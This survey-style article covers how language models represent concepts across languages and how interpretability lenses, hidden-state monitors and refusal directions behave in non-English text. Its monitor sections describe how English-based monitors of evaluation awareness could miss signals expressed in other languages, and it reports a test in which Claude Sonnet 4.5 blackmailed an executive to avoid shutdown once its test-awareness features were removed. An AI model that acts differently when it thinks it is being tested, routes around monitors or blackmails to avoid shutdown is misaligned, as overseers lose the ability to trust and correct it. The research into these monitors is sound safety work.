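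Wendler and colleagues avoided this by using only single-token Chinese words. In languages written with the Latin alphabet, fragments are easier to recognise but still easy to overlook. On one English sentence, the logit lens returned "einf" in a middle layer of Ministral and "straightforward" in a later one. "Einf" is apparently the start of the German "einfach" ("simple"). According to *Sparse Readout Prism*, both tokens draw on features for simplicity. A count of top tokens by language would have recorded a switch from German to English.

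### Concepts shared between languages

If the words in a readout are labels, the next question is whether a model has concepts that several languages share. The best evidence comes from the model's answers in experiments, not from readouts of its middle layers.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching, which means copying hidden states from one run of a model into another and seeing how the output changes. In one run, Llama-2-7B translated "book" from German to Italian. In the other, it translated "lemon" from French to Chinese. The researchers copied the hidden state at the last position of the first prompt into the same layer of the second. The result depended on the layer:

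| Layer of the copied state | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) |
| 12 to 16 | limone ("lemon" in Italian) |
| Later layers | libro ("book" in Italian) |

In the middle range of layers, copying the activations changed the output language but not the concept. By then the model had apparently determined the output language but had not yet brought in the word to translate. Dumas and colleagues note that parallel work on factual recall found the opposite order, so the order depends on the task.

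They then changed only the concept, by copying the hidden states at the word being translated, from a given layer up to the last one. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the second run produced the Chinese for "book".

Neither result shows that the concept is the same in every language. The model might have a German representation of "book" and a separate procedure for turning German representations into Chinese words. To test this, Dumas and colleagues copied an average of the hidden states for the same word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each hidden state is the sum of a concept *z_C* and a language component *z_ℓ*, the average over *k* languages is

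$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging across languages preserves the concept and blends only the language components. The correct Chinese word became more probable than when the copy came from a single prompt. If each language had its own representation of the concept, the average would be a jumble that the model couldn't translate. Averaging several prompts with the same pair of languages did not have this effect, so the improvement came from mixing languages and not just from averaging out noise. Other models, including Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya-23-8B, showed the same improvement. Llama-2 could also write a definition of the averaged concept, about as good as the one it wrote when given the word itself.

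The experiment uses no lens, so the fitting text and the length of a row can't explain its result, though they might explain a readout. Dumas and colleagues measured the answers by counting the first token of every known translation, such as "nu" for "nuage" ("cloud"), and made sure the sets they compared shared no tokens.

The averaging result rules out a simple version of the claim that models keep a separate store of concepts for each language, but the shared concepts could still be based on English. Although none of the five input languages was English, the average would have worked just as well if Llama-2 had first converted each word into an English concept. The experiment also covers only simple words, and Dumas and colleagues wonder what would happen with "Waldeinsamkeit", a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature.

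Anthropic found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* used attribution graphs, which trace the intermediate steps between a prompt and a response, to examine how the model finds antonyms. According to Willison's summary in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. This suggests that much of the computation is shared across the three languages, but it leaves open whether the shared part is English in some sense.

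Training models without English is a more direct test of whether a shared concept space depends on English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages and studied them with attribution graphs. The models had very similar features across languages, and language-specific processing emerged in the later layers. Models trained without English had the same shared structure. English is therefore not necessary for a shared concept space, though it may still shape one in a model trained mostly on English.

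Shared representations also extend to grammar. Languages often mark the plural or the past tense with an ending, so a lens that returns words is a poor way to look for such concepts. To look for them in 23 languages, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden states of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B (*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, 2025). For each language and grammatical concept, they also trained a classifier to detect the concept from the hidden states of layer 16, then identified the 32 features that most affected the classifier.

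Different languages shared up to half of these features for the same concept. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. When the researchers removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the average accuracy of the Llama classifiers fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so a small set of features accounted for most of the drop.

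A classifier can rely on information that the model doesn't use, so these figures are weaker evidence than they look. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also changed features while the models translated, and could alter the grammar of the output this way. However, they trained the autoencoders on mostly English text, which may still have favoured features that work well in English, even though they checked that the autoencoders could also reconstruct hidden states for other languages. They expect the shared concepts to be biased towards English.

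### What a swap along an English direction shows

One experiment is still good evidence for English as the working language. When Anthropic replaced "big" with "long" inside Sonnet 4.5, the model's Chinese answer changed from 大 to 长. A mere artifact of the lens could not have caused that change.

The swap shows that the model uses something in the direction labeled with the English word to choose its answer, but not that it uses the part specific to English.

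In the toy model, subtracting the row for "big" twice from the hidden state (2, 1) leaves (0, 1), with scores of 0 for "big", 0.3 for 大 and 0.5 for "cat". The model was about to write Chinese, and subtracting an English word's row changed its answer, but only because this removed the bigness that both words share. The difference between the rows, "big" minus 大, is (0.1, -0.3). Adding it twice to the original hidden state instead gives (2.2, 0.4), with scores of 2.2 for "big", 2.1 for 大 and -2.0 for "cat". This changes the language and keeps the meaning. The second change to the hidden state is much smaller than the first, so a fair comparison in a real model would have to match their sizes.

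The vectors in Anthropic's swap also come from the J-lens, so they depend on the text used to fit it. A lens fitted on Chinese would give a somewhat different vector for "big", which might work better or worse.

Comparing steering directions from different languages gives better evidence of whether English has a special role than a swap along English directions alone. Schut and colleagues found that English directions worked best overall, though English sentences may just yield cleaner directions. Together with the "large" that all three lenses returned for a German prompt, this makes it plausible that many models favour English internally. That is a weaker claim than that they think in English, and it is equally consistent with a shared concept space.

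### Checks for a claim about language

Three checks would make a claim about a model's working language much more convincing. They apply equally to claims about English and Chinese, including the claim that Qwen's meta-tokens show it thinking in Chinese.

1. Fit a second lens on the same amount of text in another language, and a third on fresh text in the original language. The third lens shows how much readouts vary by chance. If the model works in English, English words should still lead when the fitting text is Chinese.

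2. Compare sets of synonyms and translations instead of single top tokens. For the antonym question, "big" and "large" belong in one set and 大 and 大的 in the other. Each word should have its own token, so that no language has to compete with fragments or bytes. To correct for long rows and common words, researchers can subtract each word's average score on unrelated prompts.

3. Intervene along the English word's direction and its translation's, at equal strength, while the model answers in a third language. As a control, use an unrelated direction that is just as active on the same prompts. Then test separately the part that the two words share and the part in which they differ. If English is the language of the computation, the English direction should change the answer more than its translation does, and the part specific to English should affect what the answer means. If that part affects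 only which language the model writes, English is a label for the concept and not the medium of the computation.

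## Internal monitors built from English words or English data

A monitor of hidden states reduces them to a number and raises an alarm when the number crosses a threshold. It can depend on English in two ways. Its designers may give it a list of English tokens to watch, in which case it ignores a Chinese token with the same meaning. Or they may use English text to find the direction it measures in the hidden states and to set its threshold, and either may work poorly in other languages. Unlike a monitor of written reasoning, a hidden-state monitor has no text that it could translate into English first.

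### A score built on two English words

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a simple way to measure it with the J-lens. At each position, the researchers averaged the log-probabilities that the lens gave to "fictional" and "simulation", then subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar":

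$$s = \operatorname*{mean}_{\ell}\left[\frac{\log p_\ell(\text{fictional}) + \log p_\ell(\text{simulation})}{2} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{c}\log p_\ell(c)\right]$$

Here *p_ℓ* is the lens's probability at layer ℓ, *c* runs over the control words, and the mean covers the workspace layers.

The researchers computed the score at the start of each of Claude Opus 4.6's turns in transcripts of safety tests. They compared it with natural language autoencoders, which describe a hidden state in sentences. The autoencoders had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions for unspoken awareness of being tested. On those 198 and a sample of 594 unflagged positions, the score's AUC was 0.853, meaning that a random flagged position scored higher than a random unflagged one about 85% of the time.

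This is impressive for two words, but flagged positions are so rare that most alarms would be false. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that 5% of the unflagged positions exceed would catch about 44% of the flagged ones. Over all 94,000 positions, roughly 86 of nearly 4,800 alarms would be correct.

The score responded to changes that should affect awareness. Steering the model towards or away from awareness moved the score in the expected direction on all six sets of tests. Rewriting test prompts to look like real use lowered the average score on all eleven sets tried, and significantly on eight. The score was less reliable at separating tests from real use. Scores for real use centred near 1.0, and the highest-scoring tests were two to three units above that, but only 10 of 16 sets of tests scored above ordinary conversations. Gurnee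 and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept. They expect it to improve with more words and with a language model to filter out cases such as a real discussion of a novel, where the word "fictional" isn't suspicious.

Another experiment used 28 English words and fragments, including "fake" and "benchmark". Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Removing the J-lens vectors for these tokens cut the rate at which the model called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. English words evidently capture much of the concept of a test when Claude reads English. We can't tell from this result whether the same list would work on Chinese text or in a Chinese model.

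To see what could go wrong, suppose a model represents its awareness of being tested mainly along the directions of Chinese tokens such as 虚构 ("fictional") and 模拟 ("simulation"). The numbers are invented:

| Words | Average log-probability | Score against the controls |
|---|---|---|
| English words for the concept | -9.5 | 1.5 |
| Chinese equivalents | -3.5 | 7.5 |
| Control words | -11 | 0 |

If ordinary traffic scores around 1.0, as it did for Opus 4.6, a monitor that tracks the English words gives a score of 1.5, which is almost normal, while one that tracks the Chinese words gives 7.5.

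The monitor ignores the Chinese tokens, but they don't lower the English score. Softmax lowers every token's log-probability by the same amount, which cancels when the monitor subtracts the controls. How much the monitor misses by ignoring the Chinese tokens depends on how much the directions of the English and Chinese words overlap. The example assumes a gap of 6, which makes a typical Chinese word about 400 times as probable as its English equivalent. In the toy model, "big" and 大 scored 2.0 and 2.1, so monitoring only "big" would lose very little.

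In the Claude readouts that Gurnee and colleagues show, non-English labels tend to appear alongside English ones. One feature that responds to fabricated content has the labels "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" as well as the Chinese for "danger", so a list of English words would catch it. Qwen's meta-tokens are harder to catch this way, because 什么意思 ("what does this mean") has no single-token English equivalent.

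### Watching a short list of tokens

Designers can save computation by watching only a few tokens. A full J-lens readout for one layer and one position in Qwen3.6-27B takes about 1.3 billion multiplications, nearly all of them to score the vocabulary. Reading 43 layers takes 56 billion, about twice as many as the model needs to process the token.

With a list of 1,000 tokens, the designers can compute each token's J-lens vector once and store it. The monitor then needs one dot product per listed token, or about 5 million multiplications per layer. Across 43 layers, this adds less than 1% to the model's computation.

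The saving comes from ignoring 99.6% of the vocabulary, but the remaining 0.4% doesn't have to be English. A list of 10,000 tokens in ten languages, applied at five layers, would also add about 1% overhead. So overhead alone is a poor reason to use an English-only list.

If the monitor applies softmax only to a short list of words, their probabilities must add up to one. On a list of words about violence, some word would therefore look likely even when the user has asked about the weather. Comparing the words' raw scores with those of control words avoids this problem.

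A short list will miss any label that nobody expected. Nanda and his collaborators noticed 什么意思 because they were reading out the whole vocabulary, and hardly anyone would have put it on a list of warning signs. A designer could run full readouts on a small sample of traffic and add to the list any tokens that keep appearing before unwanted behaviour.

### A Russian answer to an English message

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a distressed user writing in English late at night mentioned drinking vodka, and the model replied entirely in Russian.

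Gurnee and colleagues used this transcript and five others to test whether an automated auditor could use the J-lens. The auditor, itself a Claude model, had to judge 18 claims about what the audited model represented internally. It could request a readout at any position, and each readout listed the top 25 tokens at one layer. Another language model scored each answer out of ten, half for correctness and half for the evidence.

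On the Russian reply, the auditor averaged 6.0 with the J-lens and 9.9 with natural language autoencoders. The J-lens score was lower because the auditor rejected a claim that the model represented the user as Russian from the start, before the word "vodka". The J-lens readouts at those positions contained translations of concepts into various languages but nothing specifically Russian. The J-lens also did worse on a transcript about reward hacking, but it matched the autoencoders or did slightly better on the other four transcripts.

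Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how the autoencoders work. Each consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the hidden state. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction, while the reconstructor learns from its errors. The measure of success is

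$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{mean}\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{mean}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where *h* is the hidden state, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average would give 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward does not require readable text, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries of the text up to the position in question, and the verbalizer kept that style. Translating the descriptions into French barely worsened the reconstruction, so the choice of English is mostly stylistic. Like the oracle lens's phrases, a description can express a relation, such as that the user writes in English but is a native Russian speaker.

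The gap between 6.0 and 9.9 is hard to interpret, however, because the autoencoders also supplied the ground truth, and a method will naturally score well on claims taken from its own output. The autoencoders were also the reference for the evaluation-awareness score, so its AUC of 0.853 measures agreement with another imperfect tool.

Some independent evidence supports Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' account of the Russian reply. When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language, and later found such examples in the training data. These would teach a model to look for clues to a user's "real" language. In five transcripts with replies in five languages, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before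 the reply itself and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

But none of this directly shows that the model represented the user as Russian at the earliest positions. The autoencoders often invent details, though these usually fit the theme of the text. Claims that recur across positions are more reliable. The verbalizer also starts as a copy of the audited model, so it could have inherited the same tendency to guess where a user comes from.

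Adding Russian or Chinese words to a list would not have helped the J-lens here, because the auditor could already see tokens in any language. Either "Russian" was not among the top tokens at that layer, or the claim was wrong.

### One direction in 31 languages

A monitor can measure hidden states along a direction instead of checking for words. Researchers find this direction by subtracting one average hidden state from another, as Phan and colleagues did for the critique vector, and they usually use English text to do so.

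Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, tested how well such a direction carries over by extracting the "assistant axis" from Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. This axis runs from states in which the model plays a character to its default state as an assistant. In each language, the model answered 50 questions as itself and in 30 roles, such as alien, doctor and soldier. The researchers averaged the hidden states over each response, kept only the role-playing responses that fully played the role, and subtracted the role-playing average from the default one.

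The cosine between the English axis and the other languages' axes averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. A shift of 10 units along the Spanish axis therefore changes an English-based monitor's reading by 9.1 units, while the same shift along the Swahili axis changes it by only 3.8.

Noise explains little of the difference between the English and Swahili axes. Across two separate runs, the English axes had a cosine of 0.969 with each other, and the Swahili axes 0.886. If the errors in the runs are independent, dividing the English-Swahili cosine of 0.378 by the square root of 0.969 × 0.886 corrects for noise, which raises it only to about 0.41.

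The differences follow how much text exists in each language, which Yoo and colleagues estimated from its share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The average cosine with English was 0.846 for languages with more than 1% of the pages, 0.777 for those with 0.1% to 1%, and 0.577 for the rest. The correlation between cosine and share was 0.774, and it stayed the same when the researchers included responses in which the model had not fully played the role, which were more common in languages with little text. How finely the tokenizer splits a language explained only part of the pattern. Gemma 2 27B showed a similar trend, and Llama 3.3 70B a weaker one.

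Chinese is the exception, because it has plenty of text but its axis has a cosine of only 0.621 with the English one, the lowest of any high-resource language. Its average cosine with the other non-English axes is 0.509, while those axes average 0.785 with one another. The Chinese axis is also the longest, so the default and role-playing states are further apart in Chinese than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese persona may include some rule-following, perhaps from training on politically sensitive topics. The J-lens returned "adherence" for the assistant end of the Chinese axis, but among unrelated sexual terms, so this is weak evidence.

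The J-lens readouts also show why an English word list would be a poor substitute for the direction. The top tokens at the role-playing end of the English axis were 永恒 ("eternal") and then 永远 ("forever"), while the top token at the assistant end was "recommendations". The role-playing end of the Chinese axis had English tokens such as "really" and "funny". A role-play monitor that checked only for English words would miss the strongest tokens even when the model was answering in English.

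Thresholds carried over to other languages even less well than directions. An existing safety method sets a floor along the English axis and raises any hidden state that falls below it. Yoo and colleagues compared this floor with the average default state in each language. The English average was above it, but the other 30 were below, generally by more in languages with less text. A monitor that used this floor as its alarm threshold would flag the average ordinary response in every language but English.

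These results depend on machine translations that no native speaker checked, and the threshold comparison covers only Qwen3-32B. The link with the amount of web text is only a correlation, since Qwen has not published how much text in each language it trained its models on.

### Refusal directions and other signs of transfer

Some directions are much more alike across languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. They translated English prompts into 13 other languages and found that the refusal directions for different languages were approximately parallel in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

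A monitor that uses a shared direction may still work less well in some languages, because harmful and harmless prompts may lie closer together along that direction in those languages. Wang and colleagues measured the separation between the two groups with the silhouette score. For each prompt, the score is the average distance to the other group minus the average distance to its own group, divided by the larger of the two distances. A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

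| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English has the clearest separation in all three models, though its lead in Gemma is small. The score is an imperfect guide, since two of the models separate Yoruba prompts better than German ones by this measure but refuse far fewer harmful requests in Yoruba.

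The parallel pattern may not extend to languages with very little text. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that in Qwen2.5-14B the Belarusian refusal direction was close to the English one, while those for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba diverged substantially. The silhouette score fell from 0.356 in English to 0.169 in Belarusian and below 0.09 in the other three.

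This brings the refusal results closer to those for the assistant axis, which also differed most in languages with little text. Differences in method may explain some of the remaining gap. Wang and colleagues took hidden states at the markers after a user's prompt, which are the same in every language. Yoo and colleagues averaged hidden states over the words of the response, so their direction is likely to reflect more of the language itself.

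In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), classifiers trained on hidden states to recognise grammatical English also worked to some extent in six other languages, including Japanese and Chinese. Classifiers trained on other languages transferred less well.

English is not always the best training language. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tested classifiers that detect truthful answers on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Those trained on Hindi beat those trained on English in all six comparisons. With Llama 3.1, for example, the AUC at the end of the answer was 0.963 for Hindi training and 0.924 for English.

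An AUC of 0.924 is still high, but it measures only how well the classifier ranks examples within one kind of text. Suppose a monitor has a threshold of 2, and ordinary English text scores about 1 while suspicious English text scores about 3. If every score is 1.5 lower in Thai, suspicious Thai text scores about 1.5. The AUC is as high as in English because the ranking is unchanged, but the monitor rarely flags suspicious Thai text.

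### Making a monitor work in more languages

A monitor that watches tokens should have synonyms for each concept in every language it is likely to encounter and in the main languages of the model's training text. Averaging the scores across languages can nearly erase a signal that appears in only one of them. In the invented example, the average of the English and Chinese scores is 4.5, but it falls to 1.8 if the designers add 18 more languages whose words score the same as the English ones. Taking the highest-scoring language instead keeps the score at 7.5. The highest of 20 scores will often be high by chance, so the designers should also translate the control words and take their highest score across the same languages.

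For monitors of either kind, designers can set a separate threshold for each language, for example at the level that 1% of ordinary text exceeds. This takes a fair amount of text, because a sample of 1,000 ordinary passages should produce about 10 alarms at that level but could easily produce 5 or 15 by chance. Even with equal false alarm rates, a monitor may detect unwanted behaviour better in some languages than in others, and designers can check this only with examples of that behaviour in each language. Text that mixes languages, such as Hinglish, needs its own test.

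Published results should include false alarms and their causes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 50 ordinary coding sessions for evaluation awareness, their method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. A filter could remove this specific error. Results should also give a separate false-alarm rate for each language. If 95% of traffic is English with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 5% is Thai with a rate of 20%, the combined rate is just under 2%, which looks acceptable but hides the high rate for Thai.

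## Language switching in written reasoning: causes, effects and the cost of preventing it

When a model changes language in its written reasoning, a reader can see it without a lens. The text doesn't show why the model switched, or whether the answer would have been worse if it had kept to one language. Developers need to know both, because training a model to use a single language may reduce its accuracy somewhat.

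### From R1-Zero to GPT-5.3-Codex

*DeepSeek-R1* treats R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese as a defect. It suggests that the model may mix them because its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was trained mostly on Chinese and English text.

Similar reports about OpenAI's o1 appeared in January 2025. OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes* relays a TechCrunch story that o1 sometimes reasoned in Chinese, Persian or another language even when the question was in English. TechSpot's *OpenAI new AI model switches languages mid reasoning* reports that Ted Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that the newest models often switched to Chinese partway through hard problems. OpenAI offered no explanation. In Gizmodo's *Why does ChatGPT's algorithm think in Chinese*, Luca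 Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI points out that outsiders can't verify such observations because the system is so opaque.

Users of o1 saw only a summary of its reasoning, so any foreign words they saw could have come from the reasoning or from the summary. A summary entirely in English could also hide a switch. Anthropic used a smaller model to summarise the longest chains of thought of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, about 5% of the total, and showed the rest in full. The forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* quotes this policy and adds that Anthropic's later system cards don't specify whether it still applies. The longest chains have the most room for a switch, so the summaries replaced the text that a reader checking for switches would most want to see.

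The clearest figures from 2026 are in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (also quoted in thezvi's blog post *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*). The outside evaluator Apollo Research found that 0.55% of this coding model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. In a chain of 10,000 tokens, that is about 55 tokens for GPT-5.3-Codex and one or two for the earlier models. This count misses switches into languages that use the Latin script, such as Spanish, so the true share of foreign words may be higher. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.3-Codex came out in February 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about its current models.

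*The unintelligibility is ours*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes two more of Apollo's observations: the foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English, and they were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. The first suggests that the model replaces an English word with a foreign one that means the same thing, and the second that some switching is a symptom of reasoning that has gone wrong.

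### Kinds of switch

Apollo observed two different behaviours, and a single count of foreign tokens combines them. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, sort language switches along three dimensions. They collected about 14,000 chains of thought from 17 models in 23 languages, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash describe their patterns, and grouped the descriptions using research on human bilinguals.

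The first dimension is function, or what the switch is for. A model often translates part of the question into a language with more training text, or quotes the question in its original language while reasoning in another. Yong and colleagues (2025) had earlier called this quoting pattern "quote-and-think". The second dimension is form, which includes how often the language changes and which language dominates. The third is coherence, which covers both fluency and accuracy. Reasoning on Burmese prompts, for example, read smoothly but often used words with the wrong meaning.

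Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, describe four patterns in QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, as it worked on mathematics in Chinese:

- It inserted a single word or phrase, as in "相似 triangles" ("similar triangles"). This was the most common pattern.
- It used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division".
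- It used English for stock phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer".
- It changed to English altogether when it got stuck, often without finding the solution.

These patterns need different measures. Suppose two chains of 1,000 words are each half English and half Chinese, but the first changes language once while the second changes after every word. Their scores are the same on any measure based only on the share of each language. The Integration Index, which is the number of switches divided by the number of places where one could occur, is 1/999, or about 0.001, for the first chain and 1 for the second.

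### How rewards for correct answers can favour switching

To find out when switching appears in training, Li and colleagues tested models from successive stages on the 500 mathematics problems of the MATH500 benchmark, in English and Chinese. They removed formulas and mathematical names before counting, so that "sin" in a Chinese sentence did not count as English. With Chinese prompts, they found:

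| Model | Last main stage of training | Problems with a switch | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human examples and preferences | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Rewards for correct answers | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Rewards for correct answers | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Human examples and preferences | 8.4% | 0.08% |
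| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Rewards for correct answers | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Rewards for correct answers, with a penalty for mixing | 27.1% | 0.38% |

With English prompts, none of these models switched on more than 0.6% of the problems.

Human examples are mostly in one language, and human raters prefer text they can read, so the second stage suppresses switching. Rewards for correct answers don't constrain the language of the reasoning, and switching returns. Li and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary because most of these models also went through other kinds of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

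R1-Zero seems to contradict both this account and DeepSeek's own, since it switched on fewer problems than R1, which DeepSeek trained to mix less. Li and colleagues suspect that this result came from their decoding method, which always took the most probable next token. Another possible explanation is that DeepSeek's penalty for mixing depends on the share of tokens in other languages, not the number of switches, so R1 could still insert many single words with little penalty. This fits the last column, where R1-Zero's share of tokens outside Chinese is about twice R1's, because R1-Zero rarely switched but stayed in the other language longer when it did.

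Li and colleagues also followed one small model, Tina-Open-RS1, through reinforcement learning on English problems. It has 1.5 billion parameters and started from one of the distilled models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

| Training step | Responses with a switch | Average score with a switch | Average score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
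| 600 | 58% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.69 | |

The training method, which DeepSeek also used for R1-Zero, scores each attempt relative to its group. At step 0, the average score over all responses is 0.32. If each response scores either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is about 0.47. If we also treat all the responses as one group, those with a switch get an average advantage of about +0.25, and those without get -0.08. Training therefore makes switching more likely, although language is not part of the reward.

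Training can reinforce switching even if switching only correlates with correct answers. If a habit of checking each step happened to come with more foreign words, training would reinforce both. Once every response contains a switch, as at step 1,800, there are no monolingual responses left to compare, so the reward can no longer favour or discourage switching as such. Switching can then persist even if it has stopped being useful.

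The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests a small sample of about 64 responses per step. The advantage reversed at step 1,200, when only about nine responses had no switch. It is also odd that this model switched in every English response when two larger distilled models never did. The table shows how switching could spread during training, but it is weak evidence that the larger models acquired it this way.

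### Harder problems and less common languages

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, studied more languages and subjects. They gave 12 models logic puzzles in six languages, and most of the models also answered multiple-choice questions on 18 subjects. Each puzzle has two to eight characters, and the model must work out which are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Puzzles with more characters are harder.

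A program identified the language of each line of reasoning. The researchers then measured mixing by the entropy of the language shares:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here *p_i* is the share of language *i*. Text in a single language scores 0. With base-2 logarithms, an even split between two languages scores 1, and a mixture of 50% English, 20% French and 30% Chinese scores

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2.32 + 0.3 \times 1.74 = 1.49$$

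Another base would rescale every value by the same factor.

The measure gives a chain entirely in English a score of 0 even when the question was in Hindi. As Wang and colleagues describe it, they average the shares over a whole dataset before calculating the score, so five chains in English and five in Hindi would score the same as ten chains that each alternate between the two. Because the program labels whole lines, it also mostly misses single-word switches, which Li and colleagues found to be the most common kind.

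Models mixed languages most when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese. For Arabic puzzles, R1-70B, the 70-billion-parameter distilled model, wrote in a mixture of Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. Some of the "Persian" may be misidentified Arabic, since the two share most of their script. The final answers were mostly in the prompt's language. The amount of mixing in R1 itself varied by language, with an entropy of 0.48 for French, 0.22 for Hindi and 0.01 for Japanese, so DeepSeek's training against mixing did not work equally well in every language.

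Entropy mostly rose with difficulty. For R1-70B, it was 0.11 in elementary mathematics, 0.32 in high-school mathematics and 0.39 in college mathematics. The models mixed languages more in mathematics, science and computing than in the humanities, although they were not clearly less accurate in the technical subjects. Part of this gap could be an artifact, because language-identification programs are more likely to misclassify lines full of symbols and Latin letters.

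Distilled models also mixed languages more than the models they were built on. The average entropy on the puzzles was 0.07 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.23 for R1-70B. A model can evidently learn to mix languages by imitation, without any reinforcement learning of its own. Commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours* suggest that odd features of an older model's writing carry over in a similar way when a company trains a new model on the older model's reasoning.

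### Restricting the reasoning to one script

Wang and colleagues tested whether the language of the reasoning affects the answer by restricting the reasoning of three distilled models to particular scripts. At each step of the reasoning, they set the probability of every token in another script to zero, then let the model write its answer without this restriction. They controlled scripts rather than languages because English and French share many tokens, while tokens in Latin and Chinese characters don't overlap. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models on the puzzles.

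| Language of the prompt | Unrestricted | Own script | Latin | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% |

The largest gain was for R1-70B on Hindi puzzles, from 33% to 71% with the Latin script. That is a relative gain of 115%, although the study's introduction gives it as "up to 110%".

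Wang and colleagues conclude that models reason better in the scripts that dominate their training text. The results for Latin script support this, but others from the same experiment are harder to explain. When the researchers allowed Hindi, Latin and Chinese scripts together, R1-70B still reached 66%. These three scripts presumably cover nearly everything the model writes on Hindi puzzles, so the restriction should have made little difference. On Arabic puzzles, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 35% without restriction, 49% with Latin only and 81% with Arabic and Chinese characters. Very little about the training text would lead one to expect that combination to score highest.

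Endless reasoning can't explain all of this. Without the restriction, R1-70B failed to finish about a quarter of the Hindi puzzles, and the restriction might have helped it finish. But even if it had finished them all and solved the extra ones at the same rate as the rest, its accuracy would have been only about 45%. The 32-billion-parameter model finished nearly all the Arabic puzzles without the restriction. The restriction therefore seems to do more than determine the script.

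The models may also reason better in Hindi than the 5% for Hindi in its own script suggests. Tokenizers often split Hindi characters into bytes, and a model could hardly write Hindi if a mask blocked those byte tokens.

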